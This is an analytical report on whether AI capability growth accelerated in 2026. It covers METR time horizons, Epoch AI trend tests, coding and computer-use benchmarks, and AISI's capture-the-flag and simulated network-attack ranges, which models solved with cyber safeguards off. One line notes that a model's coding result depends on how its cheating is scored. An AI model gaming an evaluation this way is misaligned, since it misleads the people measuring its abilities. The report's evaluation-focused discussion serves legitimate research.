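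Models improved at designing evaluations. METR says they were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so clearing the bar presumably didn't require a design to be useful. Two verbal ratings a year apart can't show whether the improvement sped up. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

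Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often been sceptical of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar gap at OpenAI, whose agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's horizons of 12 or 16 hours would suggest a much higher success rate.

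### Epoch AI's test for a bend

METR's three doubling times suggest that the trend steepened at some point, but they aren't a test of that, because each comes from a straight-line fit and a later starting date will sometimes give a steeper line by chance. Epoch AI published a proper test in April 2026, which compared curves across four data series.

The simplest candidate was a single straight line:

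y = a + b × t

Here y is a model's score (or, for METR's series, the logarithm of its horizon), t is time, and b is the rate of progress. Another candidate could bend once, at a date T:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

The last term is zero before T, and the rate is b + c after it. A third candidate fitted separate lines to ordinary models and reasoning models, so it allowed a sudden jump as well as a new rate.

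A line that can bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, because it is a straight line when c is zero. A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that the trend has bent. Epoch AI instead tested how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. For METR's series, it first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured the curve's prediction errors for later models. It then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process until the data ran out. A curve that has bent to follow noise will predict later models less accurately.

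The error was the root mean square, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives more weight to one large miss than to several small ones. Epoch AI chose the six-month predictions as its main measure in advance. It also checked whether dropping any single model, or any tenth of the data in the daily versions, would change the winner. It describes this check as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

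Separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models did best across the three series that showed acceleration. This places the start of the acceleration in 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. In METR's own figures, the trend since 2024 is 2.2 times as steep as the trend since 2019, which is consistent with that timing and in line with the difference Epoch AI found between reasoning and ordinary models.

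The result calls for some caution because Epoch AI already knew which models were reasoning models when it drew up the candidate curves, so the winning curve benefited from hindsight. The cause is also less clear than the label "reasoning models" suggests. Within a few months, companies began using more computing power to run each model, using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and having models write out their reasoning, and the data can't separate the effects of these changes.

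Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The three series that sped up mostly measure programming and mathematics. Companies had deliberately tried to improve at both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers.

WeirdML, the one series that did not speed up, may show how narrow the change was, even within programming. Its strict limit on submissions and ban on outside tools make it unlike the work that companies train their agents to do. A separate analysis, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, converted its results into time horizons and found that a single curve fits very well from June 2023 to February 2026, which includes the period when METR's series sped up. However, the human times in that analysis are language models' estimates. It also uses the same benchmark as Epoch AI's fourth series, so the two results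 count as one exception.

### SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench

The best-known coding benchmarks are little help in judging whether coding agents are improving faster than their earlier trend. SWE-bench Verified gives a model the code of a real project and a description of a bug, and a program then tests the model's fix. SWE-bench Pro is a harder set of the same type. Both have lost much of their value, for two reasons.

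Some of the tests reject correct fixes. For example, a test may require a function name that the bug report never mentioned. If one task in ten has this problem, a model working only from the bug reports can't score above 90%. The other reason is contamination. The benchmarks use public projects, so the real fix may have been in a model's training data, and the model can pass by reproducing it.

Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, and both effects change over time. Faulty tests lower the strongest models' scores most, because those models would otherwise have solved the tasks. Contamination tends to help newer models, which have been trained on more text published since the benchmark came out. We can't tell which effect is larger without checking each task. METR once calculated a doubling time of around 70 days from SWE-bench Verified. That estimate has the same weaknesses,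 so it isn't good evidence that software progress is faster than METR's main series shows.

Percentage scores would also be a poor guide to the pace of progress even if every test were perfect. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, a model that starts at 50% and improves by equal steps scores 73%, then 88%, then 95%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 15 to 7, so steady progress looks like a slowdown. This is one reason researchers convert scores into time horizons or index points before fitting a trend.

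Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. The review on emptysqua.re observes that people who share a code base have unwritten rules about good work, which automatic tests don't capture. A 60% score on SWE-bench therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 60% of the fixes.

Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete a job at the command line, so it is the most direct measure of terminal use. However, its tasks have changed between versions, so a score of 60% on an early version and 60% on a later one may reflect very different levels of skill. The scores could form a single series only if someone ran enough of the same models on both versions. Until then, Terminal-Bench can rank models tested on the same version, but it can't show whether progress has sped up over several years. METR's tasks are therefore better evidence of the trend in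 terminal use, although they mix it with programming.

### Was there a second bend in 2026?

The acceleration in 2024 is well supported. It appears in three of Epoch AI's four series, and curves that include it better predict the results of models not used to fit them. Reasonable changes to METR's human completion times hardly affect the doubling time. It is still uncertain how far the acceleration extends beyond work that a program can check.

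METR's public series shows little sign that progress in 2026 has accelerated beyond the already faster post-2024 trend. The interval for Opus 4.6 is too wide to establish a change, Mythos Preview has only a lower bound, GPT-5.6 Sol's result depends on how cheating is scored, and the doubling time reported in November is no shorter than the one reported in January.

The best evidence in favour comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. The report draws on results from models that Anthropic had not released. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR's overall judgement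 was more cautious, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Both ranges are entirely above 1, so if the data are sound, progress has sped up.

Part of the contrast may still come from the earlier period. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so it had no reasoning model for more than half of the comparison period. That would lower the old rate and make the new one look faster, and some of the apparent acceleration in 2026 would really be the 2024 acceleration reaching Anthropic late. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also says that the index, which uses tasks that are easy to check, might exaggerate the real improvement.

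Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One sceptic of a coming intelligence explosion wrote that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew the chart that METR was able to publish and found that the points fit quite well with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The user fitted this by eye to a handful of models, but it shows that a jump could account for some of the 1.9 without accounting for all of it.

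OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller change. On its internal version of Epoch AI's index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the leading models is 14 points a year since late 2024. Both figures appear in a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but the two estimates use different models and periods, so the difference may not be a real acceleration.

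These rates can be compared with METR's using a rule of thumb that Naam describes. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five index points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days. It would double every 111 days at OpenAI's 16.4 points a year, and every 63 days at the 29 points a year on Anthropic's recent trend line. The first two doubling times are within the range METR had measured by January 2026, while Anthropic's would be well outside it. This comparison assumes that the companies' points are equivalent to Epoch AI's and that the rule holds for stronger models, and neither is certain.

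Results from newer public models haven't settled whether progress in coding agents is ahead of its earlier trend. GPT-6 Astra leads Epoch AI's general index, but Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that it scored 164 on software benchmarks, compared with 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. The two models came out within days of each other, so the gap is better evidence of the companies' different strengths than of the pace of progress.

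The forum post on METR's January release predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been raising the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning and can't keep doing so once that share is large. METR's November results show no slowdown so far in public models, which are still improving at software tasks at about the pace that began in 2024. The evidence for a second bend comes mainly from unreleased models at one company.

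## Computer use

AI computer use has been measured for less time than programming. The main benchmark, OSWorld, dates from April 2024, and the best score has since risen from about 12% to 90%. Part of that rise comes from tasks having many steps, since a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing the whole task.

### Small errors over many steps

An agent that works through the screen repeats a short cycle. The harness takes a screenshot, the model chooses an action such as clicking, typing or pressing a key combination, the harness performs it, and a new screenshot shows whether it worked. To move a dentist's appointment, the agent has to open the calendar, find the week, open the entry, change the date and save. If it picks the wrong week, the appointment will be wrong even if it does every later step correctly.

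Errors compound in computer use as they do in AISI's 32-step simulated attack. On the same assumptions, a model completes a 50-step task about 36% of the time if its chance of success at each step is 98%, and about 78% of the time if that chance is 99.5%. The table shows what happens if each new model makes half as many errors as the one before.

| Errors per step | 50-step task succeeds | 300-step task succeeds |
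|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13% | almost never |
| 2% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 61% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 22% |
| 0.25% | 88% | 47% |

On the 300-step task, the first two models would almost never succeed, and the next three would succeed 5%, 22% and 47% of the time. To someone who tested only this task, something would seem to have changed around the fourth model, although the error rate had been halving all along.

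This calculation ignores that real agents can also notice and undo mistakes. If an agent gets 2% of its steps wrong but repairs three out of four errors, only 0.5% of its steps leave an unrepaired error. Its success rate on the 50-step task then rises from 36% to 78%, even though it makes no fewer mistakes. Agents seem to have a lot of room to improve at this. XLANG Lab and collaborators' *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found that agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them.

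### The OSWorld record

*OSWorld* (2024) introduced 369 tasks in real desktop programs and on websites, with scripts that set up each task and check the result. People completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best early model completed 12.24%, according to Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks.

XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that built OSWorld, describes about 300 faults in the test in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Some websites had changed their layout or blocked the agent as a robot. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document without making clear whether the empty line between them should change too. Both answers were reasonable, so the scoring script had to accept both.

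The repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, seems somewhat easier. With a limit of 100 steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the original, according to Codesota's *OSWorld*, and 35.6% on the repaired tasks, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results. Other set-up differences may account for some of the gap. Either way, a trend line that runs through July 2025 combines scores from two different tests.

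These are some of the best results for single models without an elaborate framework. The first two come from the original test and the rest from the repaired one.

| Date | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best early model | 12.2% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28% |
| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
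| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

Single models therefore passed the human score in the spring of 2026. The comparison is rough, because people took the test before the repairs and might do better on the corrected tasks. The highest score in Yutori's copy is 90.2%, from Intelligence Indeed's framework, which can also write code.

Frameworks and step limits make a large difference to scores. In the summer of 2025, when the best single model scored 43.9%, a framework called CoACT-1 reached 60.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Another framework, Agent S3 with GPT-5, went from 62.6% to 69.9% when it could draw on ten attempts at each task. A chart that mixes these set-ups can show a jump in scores even if the models haven't improved.

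XLANG Lab wrote in July 2025 that the higher scores demonstrated "accelerating progress". As with the coding benchmarks, percentage scores are weak evidence of acceleration, because the leading systems were then near 50%, where a gain in ability adds the most points. For the same reason, the smaller gains of 2026 don't show that progress slowed.

OSWorld now has little room left for higher scores, so researchers have looked for finer measurements. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, so that a failed run also shows where the agent went wrong. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this version, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

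### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab's own replacement, OSWorld 2.0, is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times the old test's two-minute median. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to read a guide to the company's portal, find the right amounts among receipts, bank records and emails, look up employee details in an earlier report and ask the user about an inconsistency. While it works, an email arrives that changes the task. The testers run the 31 websites themselves, so changes to outside websites can't spoil the test as they did the first version.

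Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The strict score counts a task only if the agent passes all of them, while the partial score gives credit for each one passed. If checkpoints carry equal weight, an agent that passes 20 out of 27 gets 74% partial credit and a strict score of zero. Epoch AI charts the strict score and Steel.dev ranks systems by the partial score, so the same system can have a much lower score on Epoch AI's site.

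In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported partial scores of 72.6% for the model of that name and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best partial score therefore rose by at most 18 points. The 20.6% is not comparable with OpenAI's figures because it counts only fully completed tasks.

Even that overstates the precision, because OpenAI used a later release of the test, with changed tasks and grading, and ran only the tasks that work without internet access. This subset may be a little easier, since GPT-5.6 Sol scores 62.6% in OpenAI's earlier report and 65.7% here. The comparison between OpenAI's two models is more reliable because both ran on the same subset. Astra scored 7 points higher and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75.

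OpenAI's launch page gives no strict score for Astra, but other systems' scores suggest a range. The figures below come from Steel.dev and from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the test.

| System | Partial score | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 68.3% | 31.4% |
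| Simular's Sai agent | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | 77.7% | 44.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |

If this pattern holds, a partial score of 72.6% would correspond to about 30% of tasks fully completed. That would be a real improvement on June, but far less than a tripling.

The two results for Opus 5 are a reason to be cautious about the whole series. They are 13 points apart on the strict score, although Snorkel AI lists both at the model's maximum effort and with the same type of tool. Snorkel AI doesn't explain the gap, which may be due to the change of release. The gap is wider than the one between Opus 4.8 and the lower Opus 5 result, so the choice of run can matter more than a new generation of model.

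The step budget can also affect computer-use scores. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 has a partial score of 20.3% with 150 steps, 39.8% with 300 and 49.1% with 500. GPT-5.5 gains less than 3 points between 150 and 500 steps, so it is far ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 150 steps but level with it at 500.

Agents now make different kinds of mistakes than they did on the first OSWorld. That paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. On OSWorld 2.0, agents mostly handle individual clicks well, but they forget a condition in the instructions, miss a message that arrives halfway through, guess when they should ask, or hand in work without checking it. This might explain why a large improvement in locating items on screen has led to only a modest improvement in finished work. OpenAI reports that scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether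 a model can locate items in a screenshot, rose from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 92.7% for Astra. That removes about two-thirds of the errors, yet the partial score on OSWorld 2.0 rose by only 7 points.

OSWorld 2.0 also measures more than screen work. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct calls to other programs, and used the mouse and keyboard for much of the rest. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives the agent a separate role for running commands. Some of the progress on this test could therefore come from better coding.

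### Time horizons for screen work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) made the most direct comparison between computer use and coding. It estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On two tests of computer use, OSWorld and WebArena, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. That lag is consistent with these growth rates, since a 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or one every 4.3 months over two years.

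METR called its estimate for OSWorld highly uncertain. METR had only overall scores, so it had to assume that success falls with task length as steeply as on its software tasks. The public leaderboard also mixed results from different frameworks.

Extending the estimate to 2026 takes only a rearrangement of the horizon formula:

h = t × (s / (1 − s))^(1/β)

Here s is the overall score, t is the typical length of a task (two minutes for OSWorld), and β is about 0.87, which is METR's assumed slope converted to natural logarithms. The scores in the first OSWorld table give a horizon of 12 seconds in April 2024, 1.5 minutes in July 2025, 3.7 minutes in October 2025 and 16 minutes in August 2026. This calculation is rough because it treats every task as typical in length.

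OSWorld 2.0 offers a partial check. For Claude Opus 4.8, a score of 83.5% on two-minute tasks implies a horizon of 13 minutes, and 20.6% on 1.6-hour tasks implies 20 minutes. The two scores are consistent with roughly the same ability, despite the large gap between them.

The fit is worse within OSWorld 2.0. A model with a horizon of about 20 minutes should complete around 40% of half-hour tasks, but Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed only 20 to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes and none over 163 minutes. XLANG Lab also found that tasks people find easy are often hard for agents, so human completion time may predict difficulty less well for computer use than for programming.

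If the rough time horizons are right, computer use has improved about as fast as coding but still lags behind it. METR's lower bound of 16 hours for software in 2026 is about 60 times the 16 minutes calculated here for computer use. That ratio is within the range METR found a year earlier.

The evidence for acceleration is weak. The rough horizon doubled about every five and a half months between April 2024 and July 2025, and every three and a half months over the following year. But the pace changed exactly when the repaired test replaced the original. On the repaired test, growth was fastest in autumn 2025. The doubling time from October 2025 to August 2026 was about 4.2 months, so these results give no sign of a new burst of growth in 2026.

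The old test also could not reliably detect an acceleration. If remaining faults made one task in twenty impossible to pass, the same scores would imply a doubling time of 3.4 months instead of 4.2, a difference as large as many of the disputed accelerations.

Newer results don't fill the gap. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). But graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of that test's public tasks. Ellis (2026) reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* that significant gaps remain between agents and people on long tasks in OS-Omni, a November 2026 benchmark that covers phones as well as computers. OS-Omni has no earlier scores to compare with.

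The evidence therefore supports the view that progress in computer use has been fast, at roughly the pace of coding, but not that it sped up in 2026. OSWorld 2.0 is hard enough to reveal a speedup, but this would require testing several generations of models on one fixed release, with the same step limit, and scoring them by the tasks they finish.

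## Timed hacking tasks and simulated network attacks

The claim that AI progress sped up again in 2026 rests more on hacking tests than on tests of coding or computer use. AISI runs two kinds of hacking test. Its timed tasks are separate problems used to measure the rate of progress, but the best models of 2026 solve nearly all the longest ones. Its cyber ranges are harder because a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated computer network.

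### The timed tasks

The timed tasks are capture-the-flag problems, in which a model must find and exploit a flaw deliberately left in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. A program can mark the attempt by checking that text. Each problem is self-contained and tests a skill such as reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its source code).

AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, whereas only 29% of the times in METR's enlarged set of software tasks are estimates. AISI also has few human timings for its six longest tasks, so its times are least certain at the lengths that matter most for the newest models.

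AISI's trend uses the 80% horizon. Its first estimate, in November 2025, was a doubling time of 8 months for both the 50% and 80% horizons.

By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, a large revision for three months of new data. AISI says its earlier estimates used even fewer models, so a few strong new models could have changed the estimate a lot. The February trend also starts in late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. If the November trend started earlier, part of the revision comes from leaving out years of slower progress, as with METR's three doubling times.

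When AISI left out one model at a time, it got doubling times of 4.1 to 5.0 months, equivalent to 5.3- to 7.6-fold growth a year. This range is narrower than a full margin of error because the check used the same tasks and human times throughout.

Older results also show fast progress, but they are hard to turn into a rate. Models completed 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Before April 2025, no model could complete any expert-level tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, using up to 50 million tokens per task.

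### The ceiling

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the 4.7-month trend by a wide margin that can't be measured precisely. Even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. With the same cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

A perfect score is consistent with very different time horizons. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of six ten-hour tasks and succeeds all 30 times. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 95% would do this about 21% of the time, and one with a rate of 99% about 74% of the time. With a β of 1 in the horizon formula, the first has an 80% horizon of 48 hours and the second has one of 248 hours. The difference is 2.4 doublings, or about 11 months of progress on the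 4.7-month trend.

AISI's chart therefore shows very large upper error bars for both models. The lower bounds are more informative and support the claim that the two models were ahead of the trend. AISI says a larger set of long tasks could raise or lower the horizons.

### The token cap

Besides allowing AISI to calculate a horizon at all, the cap keeps results comparable over time. The budget per task stayed the same, so larger token budgets can't explain the trend. (A token from a newer model may still cost more.)

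A fixed cap doesn't affect all tasks equally, however. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens that agents need with the time that people need, across AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks. The relationship is roughly

tokens ∝ (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1

When a task takes a human twice as long, an agent needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. An agent limited to 2.5 million tokens will often run out on tasks of a few hours, even if it has the skill to finish them. Mythos Preview finished 12-hour tasks within that limit, so it must have used unusually few tokens. A time horizon measured under a tight token limit partly reflects how efficiently a model uses tokens, and this efficiency may explain some of Mythos Preview's lead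 over the trend.

AISI then recalculated the trend with a budget of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If those models' horizons doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget, they would double about every 2.9 months with the larger one. This change is nearly as large as the revision from 8 months to 4.7.

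A large budget makes the trend steeper because newer models gain more from it. It raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the leading models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is longer than any task in the set and so depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The 2-hour figure looks low given Mythos Preview's perfect record on the longest tasks, but failures on shorter tasks or a different choice of models could explain that.

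*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, covers earlier work by AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. These amounts are large for an AI test but far less than a professional would charge for a day's work.

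The low budget cap is better for testing whether models have become more skilled at equal effort, though it holds back the strongest ones. The high cap comes closer to measuring what a determined user could get out of the models. Both trends are fast, and neither set has tasks long enough to measure much further improvement in the newest models.

### The Lyptus series

Lyptus Research, a not-for-profit group in Australia, ran the main independent study. On the grant page *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, Sean Peters describes how the group began.

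The work started as a smaller project. In *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five existing sets of hacking tasks and to models from the previous five years. He found that the 50% horizon doubled about every 5 months and was six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. But each model had made only one attempt at each task, and many of the human times were estimates, as Peters acknowledged in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025).

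The later Lyptus study used 291 tasks. According to The Decoder, the 50% horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026. That is an increase of about 360 times, or eight and a half doublings, in seven years, which fits the 9.8-month doubling time reported for the whole period.

The long-run trend in the better study is therefore about half as fast as the one Peters first found. The two sets of results also don't form a single trend. The change of method probably accounts for most of the rise from six minutes in mid-2025 to three hours in early 2026, which would otherwise mean a doubling every seven weeks. Comparing horizons across studies can mislead, even when the same person is involved in both.

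| | AISI | Lyptus Research |
|---|---|---|
| Success threshold | 80% | 50% |
| Tokens per task | 2.5 million | 2 million |
| Earlier or longer trend | 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | 9.8 months (from 2019) |
| Recent trend | 4.7 months (from late 2024) | 5.7 months (from 2024) |
| Newest models in the recent trend | Early 2026 | Early 2026 |

Lyptus also found that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when its token budget was raised from 2 million to 10 million. On the group's recent trend, an increase that large would take ten months.

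Although the two studies were set up very differently, they agree fairly well on recent years, and both point to faster growth since 2024. But the newest models in the Lyptus study came out in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview, so the study supports the acceleration that began with reasoning models but can't confirm a second one in the spring of 2026.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

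AISI built its ranges because capture-the-flag problems test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. Its 32 steps form nine milestones, which testers use to score partial progress, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends, and faces no penalty for setting off an alarm.

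*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives AISI's April results. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and got through an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never completed it and averaged 16 steps.

Opus 4.6 completed no attacks and Mythos Preview completed three, which looks more dramatic than the rise in average steps completed from 16 to 22. If we assume for simplicity that all steps are equally hard and one failure ends the run, those averages imply a failure rate of about 4.7% per step for Opus 4.6 and about half that, 2.4%, for Mythos Preview.

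Under the same assumption, Opus 4.6 would complete the attack in 22% of its runs and Mythos Preview in 46%. Opus 4.6 actually completed it in none and Mythos Preview in 30%. Ten runs are too few to rule out bad luck, but a likely reason for the shortfall is that models get stuck on a few steps that are much harder than the rest. If so, a model could make steady progress for months without completing the range, then start completing it soon after it learns to get past one of those steps.

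In May, AISI reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The increase from the earlier Mythos checkpoint's three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 37% of the time.

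Cooling Tower gives better evidence that the later checkpoint was stronger. This range involves operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The first checkpoint failed to complete it, but got stuck on the ordinary office-network sections, so its failure shows little about its skill with industrial systems. The later checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 runs and was the first model to do so.

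Token budgets matter even more on the ranges than on the timed tasks. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, 12 times the cap on the timed tasks. Under the timed-task cap, every model would have failed, so Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would not have differed in completed attacks. A model may therefore fail on a range because the testers stopped the run too early.

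AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models or show a trend. It planned harder ranges with security monitoring and active responses to attacks.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building the next range, Zero Energy, with SpecterOps, an American security company. The range simulates the network of a firm that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate office, management and research sections, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic security software on individual machines.

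Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted by AISI for the model to find. The NCSC reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A model starts with no login credentials and must obtain a specific administrator credential from the research section. AISI tells it this objective but gives it no hints.

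AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security.

| Model | Released | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Comparing that time with the five months AISI needed to build the range, as news reports often do, measures nothing because building a network and attacking one are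 different jobs.

Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence of reliability, though it doesn't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

Both Astra models reached 100%, but the newer one was 2.8 times as fast at the median, and its median cost was 2.6 times lower. Some of that difference may come from OpenAI's prices and the speed of its computers rather than from greater skill.

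The models solved the range the first time AISI used it. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI takes this as a sign of greater problem-solving ability. The range probably contributed too, because a model needs less original research when it can look for a planted weakness.

Most of the caveats concern how far the result applies to real networks:

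- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what the public versions would do.
- No security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the attack.
- One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The goal was narrow. Obtaining one credential is only part of what most attackers want to do.
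- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems.

Not all of these differences make the test easier than reality, since neglected systems would probably give an attacker more openings. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

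The missing security team is probably the most serious gap. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately in September, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 52% success rate on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So the model had hardly improved at evasion, which the range doesn't test, even though it went from failure to success on Zero Energy. Irregular also found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", which suggests that it defines a hardened system more strictly than AISI does.

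Another caveat about the pace of progress is that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems from their starting machine without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI says this put them in "a position of assumed compromise". They still had no login credentials, but they could skip the attack's intended first stage.

The mistake doesn't undermine the evidence that the Astra models are better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably had the same shortcut and still failed. It does matter for AISI's forecast that no 2026 model would solve Zero Energy, because that forecast was about the range as designed. The Astra models solved an easier version, and nobody yet knows whether they would have solved the intended one in 2026.

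### From solved ranges to a rate

GPT-6 Astra came out five months after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, but we can't calculate a rate of progress from that gap without knowing how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. CursDeGuvernare, relaying AISI's account, describes it as significantly harder, which is too vague for that calculation.

If an expert would need 40 hours for Zero Energy, twice as long as for The Last Ones, then the length of task that models can complete doubled once in five months, slightly slower than the trend AISI had already measured in February. If the expert would need 160 hours, it doubled three times in the same period, or once every 1.7 months. The results alone fit either case. Both estimates probably understate the gain somewhat, because Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in only three of ten runs, whereas GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every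 time.

The dates are also uncertain, because AISI has so far reported results on Zero Energy only for OpenAI's models. It plans to test other companies' models, and if one released before September can solve Zero Energy, the five-month gap will shrink.

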